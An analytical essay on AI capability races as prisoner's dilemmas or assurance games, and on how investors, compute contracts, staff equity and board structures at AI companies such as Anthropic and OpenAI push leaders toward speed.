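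The two fully hostile teams are in something close to a prisoner's dilemma. If both took full precautions, each would win half the time, for an expected payoff of 0.5. In equilibrium each can expect only 0.25, because the winner causes a disaster half the time. Yet if one team took full precautions, the other would gain by taking slightly fewer, so trusting each other would not help.

In the model, giving teams more information can raise the danger. Suppose the two teams are still fully hostile, but µ is 2, so that skill matters more relative to cutting corners. If neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, both choose full safety. If each knows only its own, the chance of disaster is 33%, because a team that knows it is weak takes risks to catch up. If each knows both, the chance is about 42%. The stronger team then always wins, but it takes only as many precautions as its lead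 allows. If it is ahead by 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

There are exceptions. When hostility is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capabilities than to know only their own. When each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams can make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

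In the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, each team chooses its safety level once, one team wins, and the race ends. The teams cannot watch each other and respond. Later models change these assumptions, and several reach different conclusions.

### Who bears the harm

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that Armstrong and his co-authors assume a disaster hits every firm equally, since they give each a payoff of 0 after one. Shared harm can turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Suppose we subtract 2 from both companies' payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma whenever either goes fast, to represent the risk of a disaster that would hurt both. Going fast alone is now worth 3, which is less than the 4 from both going slow. Both going fast is worth 0, and going slow alone is worth −2. It again makes sense for Vogel to go slow only if she thinks her rival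 is at least 2/3 likely to do the same.

Companies need less trust in each other to slow down when a disaster would hurt them both more. If the shared loss is 9 instead of 2, a 20% chance that the rival will go slow is enough. But they always need some trust. If Vogel is sure that her rival will race, the disaster threatens her whatever she does, so she still does better by racing. Fear of a shared disaster therefore gives companies a strong reason to agree to slow down, but no reason to slow down first.

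Katzke and Futerman use similar reasoning to argue that a race to superintelligence is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. They think such a race risks war, loss of control over the AI, and a concentration of power that would end democracy even in the winning country. In their example, each country gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race, while a country gets 2 for racing alone and 0 for cooperating alone. Their printed table swaps the last two payoffs, which contradicts their text, so they are corrected here. With these payoffs, a country should cooperate if it thinks the other is at least 11% likely to do the same. This is why they say that checks on an agreement could work even if they were far from perfect.

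Their argument is persuasive for governments that accept its premises. It is weaker for companies, because a chief executive who thinks disaster very unlikely has different payoffs. One company led by such a person can be enough to start a race. If Vogel's rival doubts the danger, it may prefer to go fast whatever she does. Once she knows this, she will go fast too, however frightened she is.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. In investment theory, it is normally better to wait when a mistake would be costly and irreversible. But waiting is worth much less when the winner gains a sizeable advantage, because a player who waits may come second. The paper concludes that players race as if there were no risk of catastrophe, no matter how large the catastrophe would be. In Vogel's game, this happens only if she expects her rival to race.

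The danger may also grow as the technology improves, so the same two companies could move from one kind of game to another. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm weighs the percentage increase in profit from further progress against the risk of disaster that progress would bring. While the risk is low, the firm continues whatever its rival does. Once the risk is high enough, it wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. Competition delays that point. In one example, firms whose profits do not depend on who is ahead stop after about one unit of progress. If being ahead matters moderately, they may continue to about 3.5 units.

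In some models, such as *To regulate or not* (2019), only developers who ignore safety procedures face the risk of harm. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also uses a private risk, which builds up over many rounds. In a single round, each player gets 2 points if both are unsafe and only 1 if both are safe. Game theorists call this Deadlock rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because the players are better off when both are unsafe. Over the whole race, two players who are always safe can expect 59 points each, while two who are always unsafe can expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding a private disaster. If the risk of that disaster exceeds about 13%, both would do better by always being safe. A company that considers only its next release may therefore see a different game from one that considers the next five years.

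### What the first company wins

The two games differed only in the payoff for going fast alone, which was 3 in the first and 5 in the second. Much of that payoff comes from what a company wins by being first. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate this prize from a second cause of racing, which is that each company counts only its own share of the danger it creates. Gan models the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three companies choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable.

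Gan asks how much one more month of delay must reduce the total danger before a company will accept it. If one rule bound all three companies, they would accept the month for a reduction of 0.25%, which makes up for getting their rewards later. A racing company demands 8.3%. Of this, 0.25 points again make up for later rewards, 0.5 come from ignoring the danger to the other two companies, and the remaining 7.5 come from the prize.

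In Gan's main scenario, the racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research, get through the period in 18 months and have a 75% chance of catastrophe. A shared rule chosen to suit the companies would cut that research almost to nothing, lengthen the period to 69 months and lower the chance of catastrophe to 6%. The chance of catastrophe from racing is 53% with two companies and 81% with four or five.

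These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes AI scenarios. Gan also assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on research, and worked out how decisive arriving early would have to be for them to do so. By this calculation, a company one year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of the prize, compared with 33% if all three are level. If arriving early were only half as decisive, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 49%. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25% instead of 75%, a racing company would accept a month's delay for a 1.7% reduction in that chance.

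The answer therefore depends largely on how long a lead lasts. OpenAI's sales stalled after the GPT-6 surge, which suggests that a company doesn't keep customers for long by being first. But if AI takes over most AI research, a small lead could grow so quickly that rivals never catch up. The companies could then go from an assurance game today to a prisoner's dilemma next year, unless the danger grew quickly enough to offset the larger prize.

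Gan's model is also a partial answer to the replacement argument. If one of the three companies cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its rivals respond by lowering theirs from 50% of their computing power to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is only 27% of the reduction a common rule would achieve. The result depends on the assumption that every company adds its own share of danger. If the danger comes only from the world's most advanced model, a company that is behind its rivals makes no one safer by slowing down.

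### Whether rivals can see and respond

Vogel and her rival chose only once, but real companies decide again every few months, which can make restraint possible even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies choose every quarter, and each will go slow as long as the other does but race forever once the other races. A company that races first gets 5 instead of 4 in that quarter, then 2 instead of 4 in every later quarter. It gains nothing by racing if it values each quarter at least a third as much as the one before.

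The threat of retaliation works only if the other company notices a breach soon enough. Suppose each company values the next quarter at 80% of the current one. A breach is then worthwhile if it stays hidden for five quarters, but not if it stays hidden for only four. The threat also fails if the next model might settle the race for good, because there would be no later quarter in which to retaliate.

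Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change their development speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than the firms can. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. They can race at full speed or pace themselves to stay level with safety research. If the risk from racing is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not. If the risk is intermediate, both racing and pacing are equilibria, as in the assurance game. If the risk is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing at all times is not.

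One of the paper's examples falls in the middle range, where both firms would prefer to pace. The leader considers slowing to the speed of safety research until its rival catches up. If the rival would then pace too, slowing leads to lasting safety. But if the rival would race regardless, slowing is worth 0.3396 to the leader and racing is worth 0.3448. So a leader that expects its rival to race will race too, giving up joint safety for a gain of about 1.5%.

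In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader gains by slowing for a while when risk is high, even against a rival that always races. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* claims the opposite, that no catastrophe is large enough to deter a race. Slowing gives the leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model a period without danger, because the danger depends on how far the most advanced firm is ahead of safety research. It doesn't do so if a rival is level with the leader and keeps going.

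Hidden progress makes pacing harder. AI companies use models internally before they release them, so rivals may learn of a breach months late. If safety research advances at half the firms' top speed and internal models stay secret for six months, a firm that cheats can build a lead worth three months of full-speed work before anyone reacts. In the middle range, Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing can last if the delay in detection is short but may not if it is long. They suggest that outside evaluators like those Amodei and Altman have promised would help, because rivals would learn about internal models sooner.

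More information can also make things worse. *Racing to Ruin* describes a temptation to stop second. A firm that can quickly see that its rival has stopped loses little by waiting for proof before stopping itself, but if both firms wait, neither stops. At intermediate levels of trust, slightly faster detection can therefore destroy an equilibrium in which both stop early, and much faster detection restores it. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, where nobody could respond to a breach, the danger rose with information about who was ahead, which is different from information about who is keeping a promise.

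Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to go slow would not hold, whereas Fudenberg and Koh find conditions in which restraint can last without outside enforcement. The results differ mainly because each company in Gan's model chooses one level of research and keeps to it, so none can punish a rival that speeds up. Gan acknowledges that the result could change if companies were able to change course. Real companies can, although their long contracts for computing power make it expensive to wait and see.

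It is also unclear how much rivals could see of each other's work. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about this because a project to build superintelligence would need enormous data centres that a foreign government could observe. But they think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because military and civilian systems look almost the same and both will be in wide use. A limit on the pace of commercial models has some of the same difficulty, because a photograph of a data centre does not show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

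### Which game are they playing?

The two games differ in whether a company would go fast if it knew its rivals were going slow. It would be more likely to go slow too if technical leads were short-lived, if it believed that a disaster would hurt everyone, and if its rivals would notice a breach soon enough to respond. A strong outsider could push the companies into a race in either game. Researchers could measure some of these facts by checking how long past leads lasted, how many customers switched, and how long companies used their models internally before announcing them. They would find it much harder to learn what each chief executive believes about disaster and whether public statements can change what rivals expect.

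A capability race can be a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, depending on the payoffs, but people often call every race a prisoner's dilemma without checking them. A 2026 Axios headline applied the term to the AI companies. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, also classifies capability races as prisoner's dilemmas, and the adoption of safe practices as an assurance game.

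Companies that misjudge which game they are in may choose the wrong remedy. In an assurance game, they need good evidence about what their rivals are doing, while in a prisoner's dilemma that evidence is useful only if the law or rivals will punish a company that doesn't slow down. Katzke and Futerman suspect that people who insist on near-perfect verification are assuming a prisoner's dilemma without saying so. A leader who mistakes an assurance game for a prisoner's dilemma may never ask whether her rivals would slow down, and she would then help cause a race that nobody wanted. The opposite mistake is to sign an agreement without penalties when one company would gain by breaking it.

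A chief executive can also make herself look better by saying she is trapped in a prisoner's dilemma, because she seems to be blaming her rivals. But she is admitting that she would keep racing if they all slowed down and she could get away with it.

The same companies can also be in different games over different measures. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), note that responsible development comes in degrees, although they treat it as all or nothing to keep their analysis simple. Vogel might gain so little by skipping a two-week wait that she would gladly match a rival who waited. But she might be tempted to break a promise to wait five months, because by June she could have a lead that her rival would never close. She and her rival could agree on the two weeks with only a way to check on each other, but for the five months they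 would probably need penalties too.

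## Which pressures inside a company push its leader to go faster?

Ines Vogel does not control everyone her decision affects, although game theory treats her company as a single player. If she announces that she is postponing the January training run until June, customers can leave, investors can withhold funding, engineers can resign and directors can dismiss her. Her suppliers will still expect payment for chips she ordered years ago.

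The best public evidence about these pressures is the S-1 that Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026. A company must file an S-1 with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it first sells shares to the public in an initial public offering (IPO). Investors can sue over misleading statements in an S-1, which makes it more reliable than a speech. Its warnings are less revealing, because lawyers list every danger they can think of to protect the company from lawsuits. Jay Ritter, an IPO expert at the University of Florida, notes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that such long lists are common.

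### Customers and revenue

Vogel's customers would not notice the delay until her rival released a better model, because the models they already use would keep working. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old. If nobody offered better models, customers would keep buying the old ones, so Anthropic would not lose 80% of its revenue by releasing nothing for six months. But customers who move to new models that quickly can also move to a rival's. Many pay only for what they use, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, so they can leave without cancelling anything.

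The third quarter of 2026 gives some idea of how falling behind affects a company's revenue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, writes that people disliked several of Anthropic's models, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic's revenue still rose from $11.6 billion to $17.0 billion. That was 47% growth, down from about 145% the quarter before. A few months of weaker models may therefore have slowed Anthropic's growth, but its sales did not shrink. However, Astra came out only in September, so some of the damage may have come later.

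A delay can even bring in money for a while, if the company moves chips from research to serving customers. Anthropic uses the same chips for both, and says customers want more computing than it can supply. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, it spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026 and at least $5.9 billion on training, research and its own use of Claude. Customers paid $16.3 billion, or nearly $7 for every dollar spent on serving them. At that rate, moving a tenth of its research computing to customers would have brought in about $4 billion more in those six months. The gain would probably have been smaller, since Anthropic might have had to cut prices to sell so much more. But a company that slows down may lose little at first and much more later, when its models have fallen behind.

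### What Anthropic tells investors about slowing alone

Anthropic warns investors that taking precautions "could slow our capability gains" compared with rivals without such limits, Yeni Şafak reports. But it also warns that its models could develop too fast for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. David Hsu, who studies technology companies at the University of Pennsylvania, told CBS News that Anthropic wants investors to fund "a race to more autonomous AI" even though it admits that safety may not keep up.

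Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's S-1 that the company will not slow down unless the whole industry does. This is his summary, not Anthropic's wording, and Anthropic did delay a training run on its own a month after the filing.

He also reads the S-1 as saying that Anthropic's main business plan is recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. In an amendment filed on 2 November, Anthropic added that it "may imminently" reach a level of AI-driven progress defined in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety rules. Rijo explains that reaching that level would trigger extra requirements.

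Amodei is therefore asking rivals and governments to limit the same process that Anthropic tells investors it needs in order to compete. If Anthropic believes its own S-1, it must expect that accepting the limit before its rivals do would badly hurt its ability to compete.

### Computing contracts already signed

By 2 November, Anthropic had committed to about $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. *Anthropic-IPO*, a German report on the first day of trading in its shares, puts the total that day at about $901 billion, with about $452 billion due by the end of 2030. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) adds that Anthropic may have to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion under agreements without fixed amounts.

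Reuters saw an earlier, confidential draft of the S-1, which listed $518 billion of planned spending with six partners. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* reports that about 80% of that sum was either impossible to cancel or owed even if Anthropic did not use the chips. "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference," the company wrote. Its contracts with SpaceXAI are more flexible. According to the draft, when those contracts were smaller, Anthropic could cancel most of the spending with 90 days' notice. They could now cost up to $120.5 billion, or about $3.1 billion a month once all the chips are running, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

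Under contracts like these, Vogel would still have to pay for the chips if she postponed her training run. She could rent them to customers instead, but she would need enough customers to use them all. Anthropic tells investors that its revenue depends on how much customers use its services, while many of its costs are fixed. Slower growth could leave it short of cash and make it more likely to default on its financing agreements, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

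Anthropic chose to sign these contracts, but waiting would also have cost it money. It had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, which it blamed partly on $5.0 billion of computing bought at short notice. Such computing costs much more than the same amount under a long contract. A leader who expects her company to grow can save money by ordering chips years ahead, but she then needs that growth to pay for them.

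### Investors and lenders

In October, OpenAI was hurrying to get commitments from investors before Anthropic's shares went on sale, two people told Reuters. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that, according to one of them, OpenAI had told investors its growth sped up after it launched GPT-6 Astra. If OpenAI had postponed Astra, it would have had less to show investors.

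Investors who dislike a delay pay less for new shares, so the company raises less money or sells a larger stake. They do not take back the money they have already invested. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each. At $70, the bottom of its first proposed range, the same shares would have sold for $12.7 billion less. But the price also depends on things other than a company's plans. In the weeks before the sale, investors lowered their estimates of Anthropic's value after a briefing on its finances, and again after the Nasdaq 100 fell 6.4% in a day.

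Lenders could restrict Anthropic more tightly than shareholders do. A company can disappoint its shareholders for years, but it has to pay interest on time, even while it holds back a model. Amodei said on the day of the listing that he would like to borrow at some point, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

### Staff paid in shares

AI companies pay much of their staff's wages in shares or promises of shares, so a delay that lowers the share price costs employees money. An engineer who loses enough may leave for a rival.

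Anthropic's listing gave its staff a reason to watch the share price over the following months. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day, but most existing shareholders had to wait up to 180 days to sell the rest, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Anthropic's next training run starts in January, within that period. Nobody outside the company can say how many employees would object to a further delay. Many signed the letter asking for tools to slow AI, and some would presumably accept a lower share price in exchange for more time.

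The seven co-founders have much more at stake on paper, with shares worth nearly $150 billion in total at the offer price. Each also sold about $280 million of stock in the offering (3,378,378 shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*). They have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. The pledge weakens their personal motive to keep the share price high, but a founder who cares about the charities still has a reason to want it high.

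### Who can outvote whom

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of shares, which give different people power over different decisions.

| Class | Who holds it | What the holders can decide |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, staff and other investors | 49.9% of the vote on general matters |
| F | A company run by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of three directors |
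| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of the other four directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners | Almost nothing |

Public shareholders therefore cannot replace Amodei or order him to speed up, even if they all vote together. But Amodei alone cannot decide how to use the Class F share. Each of the seven founders has one vote, so any four of them control it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out.

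The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, chooses most of the company's board. A board can dismiss a chief executive, so the trustees have a way to remove Amodei if they think he is going too fast. They might not succeed, because on Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. He also thinks the trustees look like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body, so they might not try to remove him.

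Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a US company form with a stated public purpose. Its purpose is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Delaware law requires the directors to balance this purpose, shareholders' returns and the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, but it does not specify how much weight each should get. Courts accept an informed and disinterested decision unless no person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve it.

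Anthropic's directors may delay a model for safety, even if the delay costs shareholders a great deal, or they may release it. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance these interests, so a member of the public who fears the model cannot sue on that ground. In a listed company, the shareholders who sue must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Directors of ordinary companies also have more freedom than people often suppose, because courts rarely overturn a decision that directors can defend as good for the company in the long run.

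### The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board had more formal power than most company boards when it dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and set up a commercial subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. The nonprofit's directors controlled the subsidiary and owed their duty to its mission rather than to investors. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board.

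Four of the six directors voted to dismiss Altman. They were Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. They said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them and gave almost no details. The other two were Altman and Greg Brockman. Brockman resigned in protest the same day.

Investors pressed for Altman's return over the weekend. Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025) notes that the board considered merging OpenAI with Anthropic, but that Amodei rejected the proposal. On Monday, Microsoft said it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI group and offered jobs to OpenAI's staff. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought Altman back.

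The employees also had money at stake. The dismissal put in doubt a planned sale of staff shares, led by the investment firm Thrive Capital, that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Some employees stood to lose millions of dollars, but others may have signed out of loyalty, from anger at the board for not explaining itself, or because nearly everyone they worked with had signed. Toner later said that staff believed they had to choose between Altman's return and the destruction of the company, and that some feared retaliation. The number of signatures therefore does not show how many employees wanted OpenAI to move faster.

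Altman's return was agreed late on Tuesday, four days after his dismissal. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair. The sale of staff shares went ahead.

People still disagree about why the board dismissed Altman. Toner said in 2024 that he had withheld information from the board, including his ownership of OpenAI's start-up fund, and given it inaccurate accounts of the company's safety processes. In a lawsuit brought by Musk, Sutskever testified that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and setting executives against one another. The law firm WilmerHale investigated for the new board and, according to OpenAI's summary, found that the dismissal came from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about safety, the pace of development or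 finances. OpenAI did not publish the full report.

If the summary is right, the crisis tested whether a board could remove a chief executive against the wishes of his staff and main investor, not whether it could slow down one who wanted to race. The directors had the legal power to remove him, but Microsoft could offer the employees jobs and computing power, and the board would have been left controlling a company with few people in it. A board that could show its staff clear evidence of danger might do better. Many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic now fear that their newest models are unsafe, and they might support directors who wanted to delay one.

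### OpenAI after the crisis

Investors pushed OpenAI to change its legal form. Those who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, agreed in 2025 to lead a $40 billion investment that could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of that year.

OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's control of its commercial subsidiary, but dropped the plan in May 2025 after discussions with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. In October 2025, it turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation and removed the limits on investors' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, and Microsoft held about 27%. The foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors, and its safety committee can stop the release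 of a model.

OpenAI's directors still have the legal power that their predecessors used in 2023. However, when the restructuring finished, mostly the same people sat on the boards of both the foundation and the company, so the foundation is less likely to overrule the company. The committee's power over releases also does less to slow research inside OpenAI.

### Life as a listed company

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, opening at $111.50 and closing at $97.17. The listing left the founders and the trust in control, but the company now has a share price that changes every day and must report its results every quarter. The Tech Portal reports that analysts' early estimates ranged from a fair value of $92 to a two-year target of $155.

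Managers may act short-sightedly even when investors expect them to. In the economist Jeremy Stein's model, from *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (1989), managers care partly about today's share price and can raise today's profit by giving up a larger profit later. Investors see the profit but not how the manager got it.

Suppose Vogel's company is publicly traded too. Releasing a product before it is ready would add $1 billion to this quarter's profit but lose $1.5 billion later, a net loss of $0.5 billion. Investors would take the unexpected profit as a sign of a stronger business and add $4 billion to the company's value. Vogel gives today's value a weight of 20% and the long run a weight of 80%. The higher share price therefore counts as a gain of $0.8 billion (0.2 × 4) and the long-run loss counts as $0.4 billion (0.8 × 0.5), so she releases the product early.

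Investors can work this out too, so they expect Vogel to have moved $1 billion of profit forward. They ignore that part of the profit and value the company correctly, and the early release has cost the company $0.5 billion without misleading anyone. But if she waits, investors who still expect an early release will take the lower profit as a sign of weakness and cut the company's value by $4 billion, so she releases early again. Stein compared this trap to a prisoner's dilemma. The trap disappears if investors can see what she did or if she stops caring about today's share price.

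A safety delay creates a similar problem, because investors may not be able to tell it from a failed training run. The company's share price may then fall even though its leader had good reasons to delay. Outside evaluators could help by confirming the reason for the delay. Anthropic's founders do not have to fear a takeover, but they still have reasons to care about the share price while the company pays staff in shares and may need to sell more.

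John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005). Of these, 78% said they would give up some long-term value to keep earnings smooth, though most of that group would accept only a small loss. To meet an earnings target, 80% said they would cut spending on things such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55% would delay a new project even at a small loss of value.

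None of these executives ran a frontier company, and they were answering hypothetical questions. Their answers also do not show that short-term pressure always speeds up AI development. Research is the main source of Anthropic's operating loss, so a manager who needed to hit a profit target could train fewer models, and might also cut safety research, which brings in little revenue that quarter. Early release is a greater danger when investors mainly want revenue to grow, as they have with AI companies so far.

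Going public may also relieve some of the pressure. The analytics firm Intropic estimates that by the end of the year, index funds will buy up to 30% of the shares Anthropic offered, according to *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026). These funds don't sell shares in response to a delay they dislike. Anthropic has also told investors that it may make decisions that conflict with their "short, medium or long-term financial interests", so they will find it harder to claim later that they weren't warned.

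### Companies with less need of customers

Google DeepMind does not need to find investors because it belongs to Alphabet, but Alphabet has other businesses to defend. Alphabet earns most of its revenue from advertising and could pay for a delay more easily than Anthropic could. But Hassabis runs only DeepMind and does not control Alphabet. DeepMind's leaders spent years asking Google for a more independent legal structure, and Google ended the talks in 2021, according to the Wall Street Journal. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, which threatened Google's search business, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group in April 2023. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the merger would speed up the company's progress in AI.

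Sutskever tried to avoid product pressure altogether when he founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024, after leaving OpenAI. The founders said the company would have one goal and one product, a safe superintelligence, and that its business model would protect it from short-term commercial pressure. It had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling anything, so some investors will fund research without a product.

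Safe Superintelligence still faces competition. Gross left for Meta in 2025. That November, Sutskever said he might release something before reaching superintelligence, partly because getting there could take a long time and partly because people need to see powerful AI to understand it. The company also had far less money than its rivals. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026, according to Mowshowitz.

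### Which people become leaders

Even if these pressures never changed a leader's mind, they could affect who becomes a leader. Someone who promised to build slowly would have struggled to raise billions of dollars for chips. Someone who objected to the pace at an existing company might have left before reaching the top. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligence, resigned in May 2024, said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and then joined Anthropic. Three of the four OpenAI directors who voted to dismiss Altman in 2023 lost their board seats in the crisis that followed.

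But selection has not removed everyone who fears AI. Amodei and six colleagues left OpenAI over disagreements about safety, and they now run Anthropic, one of the leading frontier companies. Unlike many people who share their fears, they believed that making AI safe required building the most advanced models themselves. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* described that belief in 2023 as part of the paradox at the heart of Anthropic. People who were just as worried but thought nobody should build such models did not start frontier companies. Selection therefore seems to depend more on willingness to build these models than on lack of fear.

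This is hard to prove because nobody records who never got funding or never applied for the job. Leaders may also change after they are chosen, which would look much the same from outside.

### Are founders freer than they say?

If a leader cannot be outvoted, "investors won't let me slow down" is a weak excuse. Anthropic's founders can make decisions that investors dislike without losing their jobs. They have already given up business on principle. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that President Trump told federal agencies in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's revenue kept growing and the founders stayed in charge. The refusal shows that they can accept a loss, though refusing one customer is easier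 than falling behind every rival.

Anthropic can also afford a delay of several months, but it would need to raise money or renegotiate its contracts to survive several years without growth. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, nearly twice the roughly $71 billion of commitments due over the next twelve months. If about $452 billion in total falls due by the end of 2030, the remaining payments average around $117 billion a year from October 2027. At the third quarter's pace, Anthropic's revenue is about $68 billion a year, so without growth it would fall nearly $50 billion a year short of those payments, before paying any staff.

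The founders also chose those contracts. They may have been right that Anthropic needed the chips to stay at the frontier, but they cannot treat the bills as imposed by others. A leader who wanted to keep the option of slowing down could sign shorter contracts or pay more for the right to cancel, and how much extra she was willing to pay would be a fair measure of how much she wanted that option.

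Other leaders have different amounts of freedom. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, and SpaceX's listing in June concentrated power in Musk's hands, according to The Straits Times. Neither can plausibly say shareholders would remove him for a delay. Hassabis answers to Alphabet, which could overrule him. Altman answers to a board that can dismiss him, although his staff and investors have already shown how hard it would be for the board to do so.

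## How do people come to act against their own stated view?

Several people who feared AI relied on the replacement argument when they founded AI companies. They thought someone would build powerful AI anyway, so it had better be them. Pressure from investors, lenders and staff can push a leader to go faster, but it does not explain why these founders started companies before they had any investors.

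### "Someone other than Google"

On 25 May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran. A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, and the project would support all regulation. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation". Altman's email came out in Musk's later lawsuit against him and appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*.

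That November, in an email that OpenAI has since published, Altman planned a rule requiring the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. The rule did not cover development. The founders announced OpenAI in December.

Even if Altman was right that nobody could stop AI, that was not enough reason to build it, because he could have campaigned for regulation or worked on defences instead. To justify building AI, a founder must also believe that his company will be safer than the one it overtakes, and that joining the race will not make it much more dangerous.

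Amodei and his six co-founders reasoned similarly when they left OpenAI and started Anthropic in 2021. Their thesis, as Dubach (2026) summarises it in *Two Anthropics*, was that powerful AI would arrive whether or not safety-minded companies reached the frontier, so such companies had to be there. They also expected competition on safety to raise their rivals' standards.

### The Race to the Top

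Amodei calls this competition on safety the "Race to the Top". He says it means showing that responsible practices are possible and giving rivals selfish reasons to copy them, not building safe AI before others build unsafe AI. For example, many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

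It is hard to tell how much rivals have copied Anthropic's safety practices. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have safety frameworks that resemble Anthropic's, but Dubach points out that the companies faced similar pressure from regulators and might have written similar rules anyway. Access for independent evaluators is a clearer case of copying, because OpenAI promised it after Anthropic had. Dubach suggests checking whether safety practices spread between companies faster than capabilities do, and in May 2026 he thought capabilities were spreading faster.

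Amodei concedes that a leading company speeds up the whole field, but he argues that Anthropic's track record "validates the overall strategy", because the company has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. Those sacrifices are evidence that Anthropic is careful, but they don't show how much faster its rivals moved because they had Anthropic to compete with. thezvi thinks Anthropic draws other companies into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top, and that this does more harm than good if even the best current safety practices are inadequate.

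The Race to the Top is also in some tension with the replacement argument. If rivals copy Anthropic's safety practices, some of them might copy a slowdown too. Amodei could answer that rivals copy what helps them recruit, and that a slowdown would hurt them too much. This is more plausible for a delay of a year than for one of two weeks.

### Musk's pause letter and Musk's company

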